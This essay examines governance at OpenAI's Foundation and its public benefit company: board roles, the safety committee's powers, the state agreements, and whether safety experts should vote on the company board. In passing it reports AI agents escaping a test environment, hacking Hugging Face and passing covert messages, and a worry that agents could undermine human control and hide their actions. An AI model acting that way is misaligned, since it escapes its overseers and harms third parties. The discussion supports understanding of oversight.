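# Independent academics on the boards of AI companies and the nonprofits that control them

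## The two kinds of board and the academics who sit on them

Some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence answer to both their own board of directors and a nonprofit or trust meant to hold them to a public purpose. The best-known example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and still has a nonprofit controlling it. Academics have sat on that nonprofit's board since 2021. One of them, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, now chairs its safety committee and votes on the board's decisions. He attends meetings of the company's board but has no vote there.

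### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors is the small group of people with final legal authority over an organisation. The directors hire the chief executive, approve the budget and the largest deals, and can dismiss the chief executive if they lose confidence, but they don't run the organisation day to day. Most boards meet a handful of times a year and leave detailed work, such as checking the accounts, to committees of a few members each. The board exercises its power as a body, by majority vote, so a single director can ask for information, argue and vote but can't give orders to staff.

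Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward the organisation and its purpose. Care means, roughly, informing yourself before you decide. Loyalty means putting the organisation's interests ahead of your own and those of any other organisation you work for.

The object of that loyalty depends on the kind of organisation. An ordinary company's shareholders own it, elect its directors, and can vote them out or sue them for disloyalty. A nonprofit has no owners. It can make a profit but can't pay it out, and its directors serve the charitable purpose in its founding documents. If they stray from that purpose, it is mainly up to the state's attorney general to take them to court. This is why the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, spent about a year reviewing its plans before it restructured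 in October 2025.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls somewhere between the two. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its charter names a public purpose. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. The directors decide how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and only if they hold, individually or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

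Suppose a PBC could either sell a product at a high price or give it to schools for free. A director of an education charity would ask which choice does more for education. A director of the PBC must ask that too, but must also consider what the gift would cost the shareholders. Someone who sits on both boards must apply each standard in turn. Under an agreement with California's Attorney General, OpenAI's company board follows a stricter rule for safety decisions, but the ordinary balancing applies to its other decisions.

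### Directors, trustees, observers and advisers

People who sit on a board can have very different powers. A director has a vote, a right to the information needed to use it, and a fiduciary duty.

Many universities and charities use "trustee" for people whom a company would call directors. In the stricter sense, a trustee holds property or powers for someone else's benefit, and courts generally expect more of trustees than of company directors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own arrangement, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect members of the company board and leave the voting on company business to those directors.

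A non-voting observer may attend board meetings and receive the papers. A contract, often one negotiated by a large investor, grants this right and sets its limits. Companies can commonly ask an observer to leave while the directors take legal advice. Observers can try to persuade the directors but don't take part in their decisions, so they don't normally owe the company a director's fiduciary duty.

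Members of an advisory board give advice when the company wants it, owe no fiduciary duty, and see only what the company chooses to show them. The company can ignore their advice or shut the board down.

Kolter is both a non-voting observer on the company's board and a full director of the nonprofit, whose directors choose the members of the company's board.

### How OpenAI is built

OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for larger-scale research. For the next six years, the nonprofit's board governed that business directly and was the only board that mattered. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the restructuring of 28 October 2025 turned the nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation and the business into OpenAI Group PBC, which has its own board. Both have the same stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across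 most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

The Foundation controls the company without owning most of it. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47. The Foundation's control comes from voting and governance rights that no other shareholder has. According to OpenAI, these rights let the Foundation appoint every member of the company board and replace any of them at any time.

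The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out that only the Foundation can appoint company directors, but others can also remove them. A director could therefore be removed without the Foundation's agreement, though only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, the company it controls. It also holds a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. Its grants for that year came to about $41 million.

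The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation board, but it oversees safety across OpenAI, including the company. It can require the company to halt a release, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes as a veto on new models.

### The Foundation board in late 2026

Eight of the OpenAI Foundation board's eleven members were in place by mid-2026. Two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards on the same day in July. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the choice as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the eleventh member in September.

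| Director | Background | Joined | Role on the company board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI start-up Sierra | November 2023 | Chair, with a vote |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Rejoined March 2024 | Votes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | 2018 | Votes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Oncologist; former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Votes |
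| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Votes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Votes |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | Non-voting observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of Global Infrastructure Partners, now part of BlackRock | January 2025 | Votes |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Votes |
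| Robin Vince | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | July 2026 | Votes |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; government adviser on AI | September 2026 | Non-voting observer |

Nine of the eleven directors have a vote on both boards, and Taylor chairs both. OpenAI says this much overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Kolter and Christiano are directors of the Foundation only.

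OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. Christiano very probably fills that place. The OpenAI Foundation didn't say so outright when it announced his appointment, but it connected the appointment with the commitments made during the attorneys general's reviews, and he has exactly the combination of roles OpenAI had described. The one mismatch is that OpenAI had spoken of a director who would "transition" to the Foundation alone. That sounds like a sitting member giving up a vote at the company, but all the sitting members kept theirs, and Christiano was a newcomer.

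An academic director here means a voting director whose main post is at a university or a university research centre. Kolter qualifies. When he joined, OpenAI (2024) described him as a professor of computer science and head of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon, where he had worked for twelve years. He studies the robustness of AI systems, meaning whether they keep behaving properly when given unusual or hostile input. He developed some of the first deep-learning models with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. In 2023 his team showed that a computer could automatically search for text that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards. He has held industry posts alongside his university one, including at Bosch and the AI security start-up Gray Swan.

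Nakasone is harder to classify. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes a second career in education since he left government, during which he founded Vanderbilt University's Institute for National Defense and Global Security. He votes on both boards, and if the institute is now his main job, on a literal reading he is also an academic director. But he made his career in the army and as head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, and he brings that experience to OpenAI, so it seems more sensible to call his a lesser university tie.

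Desmond-Hellmann was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, before she moved to the Gates Foundation in 2014. Since then she has worked in philanthropy and served on company boards.

Christiano has more direct experience of AI safety than anyone else on the board except perhaps Kolter, and he is not an academic. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He contributed early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He founded the Alignment Research Center, an independent nonprofit. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models, but will now stay out of model evaluations there and anything that concerns OpenAI. In *Personal statement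 on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was joining to support safety oversight through the SSC, and that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

The SSC therefore includes the board's two AI safety specialists, and Kolter chairs it. D'Angelo and Nakasone, who both vote on the company board, are also members.

### Academic members since 2021

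Helen Toner joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2021. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies policy on AI and other technologies, so her expertise was more in governance and security than in building models. She was one of the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and she left the board when he returned days later.

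The new board formed at his return included another academic, Lawrence Summers, though few people thought of him as one in that setting. He was an economics professor at Harvard and had been the university's president. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024), a one-page roster from March of that year, identifies him only as a former US Treasury Secretary. He resigned in November 2025, after two years on the board, following the release of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, which was unrelated to OpenAI.

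Kolter, a university researcher in machine learning, joined OpenAI's board and its SSC on 8 August 2024. The committee then included Altman and several of OpenAI's technical staff, and its task was to make recommendations. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and it gained the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

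Until the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI had a single governing board, and each of these people had the same vote on it as any other director. The restructuring gave the company its own board and gave every Foundation director except Kolter a vote on it. Summers was still a director, so he had a vote on both boards for about three weeks. Unless one counts Nakasone, Summers's resignation left Kolter as the only academic director, and no academic has had a vote on the company board since.

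## The case for an expert on the nonprofit board who is kept off the company board

The main defenders of Kolter's position are those who created it or hold one like it: the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI, Kolter himself and, since September 2026, Christiano. Their reasons, given in press releases, an interview, a blog post and a legal agreement, combine into one argument. Judging whether an AI model is safe to release takes technical skill, so someone with that skill should lead the committee that decides. That person can refuse a release more easily if he owes nothing to the company's shareholders, so he should stay off the company's board. He doesn't need a vote on that board as long as he can attend its meetings and read its papers.

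The arrangement looks strongest when compared with OpenAI's first proposal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) recounts that the December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects in health care, education and science, with no more power over the company than any minority shareholder. The Attorneys General of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, negotiated for better terms over the following months. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings welcomed a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security". In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*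 goes further, claiming "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Even Not For Private Gain, which thought the restructuring was a loss for the public overall, called the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions the most important improvement on the original plan.

### Why a specialist should lead

When OpenAI appointed Kolter in August 2024, it described him as "an invaluable technical director for our governance". The questions he expected to face suggest why. In an interview with O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, Kolter asked whether an AI agent that reads malicious text online might accidentally leak private data. He worried about the security of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and about models that make people much better at designing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.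 He also considered chatbots' effects on users' mental health part of the committee's job. Some of these problems, he said, "have no real analogues in traditional security".

A director without technical training can ask whether the company tested for such dangers, but will find it much harder to judge whether the tests were any good. A director who can't judge the tests has to rely on the company's account of the results.

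The OpenAI Foundation gave similar reasons for appointing Christiano, citing his research and his experience evaluating advanced models in government. It also presented him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and wrote that governance is stronger "with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

Christiano expects that AI systems may be able to do all AI research themselves within several months to several years. Each improvement would then make the automated researchers better at finding the next one. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents by rewarding them for results, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He put the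 risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and stressed that these were rough statements of belief. He doesn't think OpenAI, or the industry, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

Christiano defends the seat without vouching for the company. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to apply to a committee that meets in private. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential, but he later testified in court that it had.

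Some critics accept the case for expertise. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, told O'Brien that Kolter "seems like a good choice to be running this". Calvin was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff. All of this supports putting a specialist on the safety committee, but keeping him off the company board needs a separate argument.

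### Why the specialist should stay off the company board

Neither attorney general explicitly said why the committee's chair must not be a company director. The most likely reason is to keep OpenAI's safety mission from being "diluted by the pecuniary interests of the PBC", which Jennings listed among the aims of her review.

Company directors spend much of their time approving budgets, setting sales targets and deciding what to promise investors, and shareholders' returns are a legitimate consideration in those decisions. By the time a new model comes up for a safety decision, a director who sits on both boards may already have voted for a budget that depends on launching it. Kolter, who is not on the company board, has cast no such vote, and his duty is to the Foundation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit.

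The company's shareholders also can't vote Kolter out, because he has no company seat and they don't choose the Foundation's directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a company director, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A director who kept blocking profitable releases could lose his company seat this way. That risk was remote when the restructuring closed. The Foundation and Microsoft together held 53 per cent of the shares, so if every share carried the same vote, a two-thirds majority would have needed at least one of them. The risk could grow as the company issues more shares.

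A seat on the company board would also give Kolter little voting power. If he joined its nine voting members, they could still outvote him nine to one. His formal power over releases comes from the SSC, which belongs to the Foundation.

One objection is that the Foundation also has a financial stake in OpenAI, through its shares and its warrant for more. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant, which depends on a steep rise in the share price, could tilt the SSC towards speed when caution would serve the public better. A director who sits only on the Foundation's board owes no duty to the company's other shareholders, but still serves an organisation that grows richer when the company does. Whether that matters depends heavily on a rule about what directors may consider, which the attorneys general had OpenAI put in writing.

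### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Department of Justice (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring took effect. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. The superior court in San Francisco settles disputes under the MOU, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

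Jennings issued her own Statement of No Objection after securing much the same commitments. She acted as the legal representative of the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are all of humanity. The table matches the main provisions, using the paragraph numbers that Not For Private Gain gives for Delaware.

| Commitment | California MOU | Delaware statement |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Paragraph 8 | Paragraph 6 |
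| The SSC stays with the Foundation and has an approval right | Paragraph 9 | Paragraph 7 |
| The SSC's chair stays off the company board but may observe it | Paragraph 10 | Paragraph 8 |
| The SSC can halt a release | Paragraph 11 | Paragraph 9 |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation board within a year | Paragraph 14 | Paragraph 12 |
| Directors on both boards take annual training on their duties | Paragraph 21 | Paragraph 19 |

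Under the mission-only rule (paragraph 8), OpenAI had to write into the company's charter that the company board decides safety and security issues by the mission alone, without considering stockholders' "pecuniary interests" or anything else. The Delaware wording is almost identical. On these issues, the rule replaces the balancing that a PBC's directors normally do. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost the company $2 billion in sales. Directors can weigh that loss if the delay is about adding a shopping feature, but not if it is about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

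The rule also largely answers the worry about the Foundation's wealth, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder and its returns are excluded along with other stockholders'. Paragraph 8 applies the same standard to decisions by members of the SSC. The company can't change that part of its charter without the Foundation's written approval.

But the rule only covers "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of the phrase. It might or might not include a safety team's budget or a contract with an army. The rule also restricts only the reasons directors may use, so a director could still decide to release a risky model because it will help doctors, or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Both arguments appeal to the mission, and both favour the profitable choice. Outsiders can't easily tell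 whether a director believed the argument or merely found it convenient. Not For Private Gain therefore urged the attorneys general to insist on written records of the SSC's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision.

**The committee's approval right (paragraph 9).** The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. Its authority comes from a resolution on safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", which the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The company also had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions in this area.

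The word "development" matters because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the version of Christiano's statement posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that most of the risk of human extinction comes from training models and running them internally, so a power to delay releases would not prevent it. As worded, paragraph 9 covers more than releases, but how far the right extends in practice is harder to know. The paragraph ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, which outsiders can't check because neither the 2024 resolution nor the contract is public. Bonta's office was entitled to a copy of the contract. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

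OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, sets thresholds of dangerous capability. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can demand extra safeguards or stop a release even when those thresholds would allow it. For example, if a model scores just below the threshold for helping with biological weapons, but the committee's chair considers the test too easy, the committee can ask for a harder test or refuse the release even though the model passed. Nothing in the paragraph lets the committee approve a model that has failed.

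Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but the MOU uses the stronger verb "require". OpenAI must also give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

In paragraph 14 of the MOU, OpenAI agreed that within a year "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), in addition to the SSC's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" suggests someone who was already a director in October 2025, as did OpenAI's talk of a "transition", and that would rule out Christiano. The word could also mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, which would include him. Jennings's office left the word out of its summary of the Delaware commitment and asked only for at least two directors who don't serve on the company board.

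Critics of OpenAI have mostly taken the looser view. In 2025 Not For Private Gain encouraged the Foundation to use the requirement as an occasion to appoint a new director with relevant expertise. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, concludes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement "but just barely", about six weeks before the deadline. Appointing a new director did affect the balance of the Foundation board, however. The board has two Foundation-only directors and nine who also vote on the company board. If one of those nine had left the company board instead, it would have had two and eight.

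Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take a yearly course on the duties they owe to each, so that they put the mission ahead of private interests. The company's chief compliance officer teaches it with outside lawyers. Kolter and Christiano don't need the course because they each sit on only one board. The requirement lends some support to keeping the chair off the company board, because the two sides evidently thought that serving on both makes it harder to keep the duties apart. But a yearly course is a modest remedy, and a company officer is an odd choice to teach people whose job at the Foundation is to oversee the company.

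### What an observer is entitled to

For most observers, attendance wouldn't make up for the missing vote, contrary to the remaining part of the argument. Delaware's corporation statute lets directors inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to their role, while observers have only the access their contract provides.

An observer is also usually loyal to someone other than the company. In 2019 the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that two non-voting observers at Tibet Pharmaceuticals did not share its directors' potential liability for misleading statements made when the company sold shares to the public. Its reasons included that the observers had no vote, that shareholders could not vote them out, and that they were aligned with the investment firm that had put them there. Such an alignment is a reason for a typical company to be wary of observers, but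 at OpenAI it is the purpose of the arrangement. Kolter attends the company's board meetings on behalf of the Foundation, to which he owes a director's full duties.

Companies send observers out of the room during legal advice because an outsider's presence may end the company's usual right to keep conversations with its lawyers out of court. Observer contracts often also let the company exclude observers from discussions where the investor who appointed them has a conflicting interest.

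Paragraph 10 of the MOU is broader, giving the SSC's chair "full observation rights to attend all PBC Board and committee meetings", with no exception for legal advice or conflicts of interest. The natural reading is that the company can't ask him to leave, but its lawyers might argue for an unwritten exception because the paragraph doesn't mention legal privilege. Such an exception could matter a good deal, since the chair of the safety committee would have good reason to hear the company's lawyers explain how much liability a dangerous model might create. The Foundation and the company could address this by agreeing to share privileged material, as parent companies and their subsidiaries often do.

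The chair also receives everything "regularly shared" with the company board, plus any other information the board gets about safety and security. A one-off paper on a merger might fit neither description. The paragraph also covers only what reaches the board, which is a bigger gap. If managers don't report a problem to the directors, the chair won't learn of it by observing the board.

Kolter has other ways to get information. Under paragraph 13, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Kolter can also use the SSC's authority to review the company's practices. These routes depend on someone knowing what to ask for, which is another reason to have a specialist as chair.

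His right to attend is also unusually secure. An investor's observer commonly loses the seat when the investor sells its shares or the contract runs out. OpenAI promised a state attorney general that the expert could attend, and it can't withdraw that promise without the attorney general's consent.

Christiano has weaker protection than Kolter. Paragraph 10 of the MOU covers only the SSC's chair, and paragraph 14 doesn't mention observing, so Christiano's place as an observer depends on what OpenAI and the Foundation have announced. If the company wanted to hold a discussion without him, the MOU would give him no clear ground to object, though Kolter could stay.

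The case for the arrangement is fairly good when it comes to information. Kolter can hear the commercial argument for a release while the company board is still discussing it, question the people making it, and take what he learns to a committee where he does have a vote.

### Following one release through the votes

Suppose the company wants to release a model in two weeks. The model has passed the tests in the Preparedness Framework, but Kolter and Christiano believe the tests missed a dangerous ability.

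The company board discusses the launch first. The two specialists, Kolter and Christiano, attend and explain their concern but have no vote at this stage. The nine voting directors then decide, and if all nine are present, five votes are enough to go ahead.

The launch then has to go through the SSC. In November 2025 the committee had four members, according to O'Brien: Kolter and three directors who also sat on the company board. Two of those three are D'Angelo and Nakasone. The third was Seligman when OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024. If all four are still members, Christiano's arrival brings the committee to five, with two directors who sit only on the Foundation board and three who sit on both boards.

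OpenAI hasn't published the committee's voting rule. Under Delaware's default rule, a board committee decides by a majority of the members present, provided that a majority of the committee attends. Under that rule, Kolter and Christiano, the committee's only two AI safety specialists, need the vote of one of the three overlapping members to stop the release. If all three vote for the model, it goes ahead by three votes to two.

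| Body | Votes | Foundation-only directors | Overlapping directors | Extra votes the two specialists need, if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | 9 | 0 | 9 | They can't vote |
| SSC, if its 2025 members remain | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Foundation board | 11 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

Before Christiano's appointment, when the committee had four members, Kolter needed the support of two of the other three to win a vote to halt a release. With Christiano's vote, he needs only one more.

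A tie would raise a different problem, for example if one overlapping member missed the meeting and the committee split two against two. The tie would block the model's release if the company needs the committee's consent, but not if the company can proceed unless the committee votes to stop it. The approval right in paragraph 9 suggests that consent is necessary, while the power to "require" safeguards in paragraph 11 sounds more like a vote to intervene. The contract between the Foundation and the company presumably settles which rule applies.

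Suppose Kolter and Christiano win over one colleague and the committee halts the release by three to two. A board can ordinarily take back a decision it has delegated to a committee. A motion on the full Foundation board needs six votes, so the nine directors who also sit on the company board could overrule the committee. The MOU makes this harder, because OpenAI promised that the SSC "will continue to have" its power to halt a release. Overruling the committee would expose OpenAI to the accusation that it had broken that promise, and reducing the committee's authority would require advance notice to Bonta's office.

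The majority could instead enlarge the committee, which would draw less attention. The MOU restricts who may chair the committee but not who else may join it, so the Foundation board could appoint two more directors who also sit on the company board and let the committee vote again.

If the company ignored the halt, the Foundation's last resort would be to replace the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people who would vote on that are company directors themselves.

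The mission-only rule matters because the two Foundation-only directors can't stop a release on their own at any stage. They need support from directors who also help run the company, and the rule governs what those directors may consider. Without it, an overlapping director could agree with Kolter that the model was somewhat dangerous and still lawfully conclude that the revenue justified the risk. Under the rule, that director must either reject Kolter's judgment of the danger or find a reason within the mission to accept the danger. Both are hard to do casually in front of two specialists who know the evidence. The arrangement puts the expert in a strong position to persuade his colleagues, but it doesn't give him the veto that the phrase "authority to halt a release" might suggest.

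### Who could remove the chair

An expert who needs his colleagues' votes to stop a release may also need them to keep his job. Neither the company's shareholders nor the company board acting as such can dismiss Kolter, but the Foundation board may be able to.

The MOU names Kolter as chair only at the moment the restructuring took effect, and Jennings's office described him as the chair "initially". Neither attorney general secured a fixed term for him. Boards normally choose committee chairs by majority vote, so six of the eleven Foundation directors could probably replace him as chair while leaving him on the board. His successor couldn't be a company director, which gives him some protection. Christiano is currently the only other person who qualifies. To install anyone else, the board would have to recruit a new Foundation-only director or persuade an overlapping one to give up a company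 seat.

Removing him from the Foundation board altogether would depend on its bylaws. The nonprofit's board has removed a director before. In November 2023, four of its six members took Altman off the board and dismissed him as chief executive. The nine directors who sit on both boards make up more than three-quarters of today's Foundation board, so they could remove him under either a simple-majority or a two-thirds rule. Removing him during a dispute over a dangerous model would be drastic and very visible. OpenAI has also promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance, which would arguably include dismissing the chair of the safety committee.

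### The attorneys general as the last line of defence

If the overlapping directors ignored the mission-only rule, the attorneys general would be mainly responsible for enforcing it. Not For Private Gain argues that they could act if the SSC let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission. But they would need to know what had happened. The MOU requires members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff to be available to meet it four times a year. It has no similar provision for the SSC or its chair, so Kolter would have no regular meeting at which to tell the state if he were outvoted.

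Bonta has shown that he is willing to go to court. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI because its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment the previous July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and asked a judge to make the company change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

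The suit makes the threat of outside enforcement more credible, but it also weakens Bonta's earlier endorsement. A year after he said safety would come first, he alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, and it names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. It also quotes Christiano, without naming him, on the risk of an irreversible loss of control, a warning he published the day he joined the Foundation's board.

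## The case for giving experts a vote on the company board

People who want experts to vote on the company board argue that safety depends mostly on decisions about money, staff and strategy made well before a release. By the time Kolter and his committee review a model, the company has already hired the people who built and tested it, bought the computing power and perhaps promised the product to customers. The company board makes or approves the largest of these decisions, so an expert who votes only at the Foundation votes too late to influence them.

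A power to halt releases would not have helped in the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, because the decisions at issue were about testing. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from disclosures by OpenAI and its researchers. By 12 May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving each other messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI was not running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

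The same episode is weaker evidence for a company vote. OpenAI's employees made those decisions, some within days, and boards don't vote on whether to restart a test. A director could have influenced the decisions only in advance, by funding better monitoring, choosing a different executive to run the work or insisting that staff report such incidents upward. *Not For Private Gain* itself calls for dedicated staff for the SSC and more directors who sit only on the Foundation board.

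### What a company board decides

Five kinds of decision normally belong to a company's board, and each affects safety well before a release review.

**The chief executive's appointment and pay.** The board appoints the chief executive, who chooses the heads of research and safety and settles their disputes. The board also decides what to reward when it sets the chief executive's pay. In March 2026, the compensation committee of Alphabet, Google's parent company, granted chief executive Sundar Pichai stock awards with a target value of about $385 million, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). About $301 million of that depends on Alphabet's returns to shareholders and on the growth in value of two subsidiaries, the self-driving car company Waymo and the drone-delivery company Wing. The rest vests over time, and none of the $385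 million depends on a measure of safety.

The budget determines how many people test models, protect their weights and watch AI agents at work. A safety committee can refuse a release because too little testing was done, but by then it is too late to hire the testers the company needed a year earlier.

Safety research competes with model training and paying customers for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, who co-led it, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had a single board with authority over the whole business at the time, so its directors' full voting power didn't prevent the shortage. Buying a lot of capacity creates a different pressure,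 because a company facing years of data-centre bills needs the sales from its next model.

A large contract can fix who will use a model, for what purpose and by when. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed its Pentagon contract. A committee that first sees such a contract after the company has signed it can still ask for safeguards, but the company is already obliged to provide the service.

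Selling shares to the public brings in owners who expect growth, and executives must then report to them every quarter. The terms of an offering could also affect the Foundation's position. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that, after an offering, the Foundation's special Class N shares will keep their power over company directors and the SSC will keep its contractual rights.

The Foundation can influence all five decisions indirectly, because it appoints company directors and can remove them. This power is most effective over the choice of chief executive, though even that takes an extra step. In 2023 the single board could dismiss Altman by its own vote. Now the Foundation might first have to replace several company directors, and the new board would then have to vote to dismiss him. The Foundation also has real influence over a share offering until the sale happens, but much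 less over contracts and chip purchases, because new directors inherit what the old ones signed. Replacing directors because the testing team is too small would be far too drastic a way to correct a budget.

The SSC's approval right may cover some of these decisions directly. A budget for protecting model weights probably counts as a safety and security matter, though the chief executive's bonus probably doesn't.

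### What a vote adds to a seat in the room

Kolter can already attend and argue, so the case for giving him a vote rests on what a director can do without a majority.

Under Delaware law, a board or committee can act without meeting if every member consents in writing. Alphabet's compensation committee met five times in 2025 and acted by written consent eighteen times. A single voting member can force the others to meet and discuss a decision by refusing to sign, but an observer can't, because only members' consent is required.

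Each vote also counts for more on a committee, because committees are smaller than the full board. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that its company board would have separate committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations and governance, all made up of independent directors. On a compensation committee of three, an expert who wanted the chief executive to lose part of a bonus after a serious safety failure would need to persuade one colleague. Kolter, as an observer, can make the same argument to the committee but would need to persuade two of its members.

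A director can also vote no and have the minutes record it. If the company is later sued or investigated, the minutes will show that the board heard a specific warning and went ahead. That possibility gives the other directors a reason to take the warning seriously. An observer can voice the same objection but has less standing to insist that the minutes include it.

These powers are modest, and the expert must learn of a problem in time to use them. But they are more than Kolter has at the company now, and they apply to decisions that the SSC may never see.

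### The "fragmented governance" argument

OpenAI says it seats Foundation directors on the company board to ensure that its mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together", and "to avoid fragmented governance". The worry about fragmentation is reasonable, because two boards with different members can work from different facts and give management contradictory instructions.

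But the same reasoning counts against denying the safety chair, Kolter, a vote on the company board. If governance fragments when different people decide about the business and the mission, then excluding him fragments it on safety, where the two boards most need a shared understanding. The 2026 appointments made the gap more obvious, because the bankers Vélez and Vince received votes on the company board and Christiano, a safety specialist, did not.

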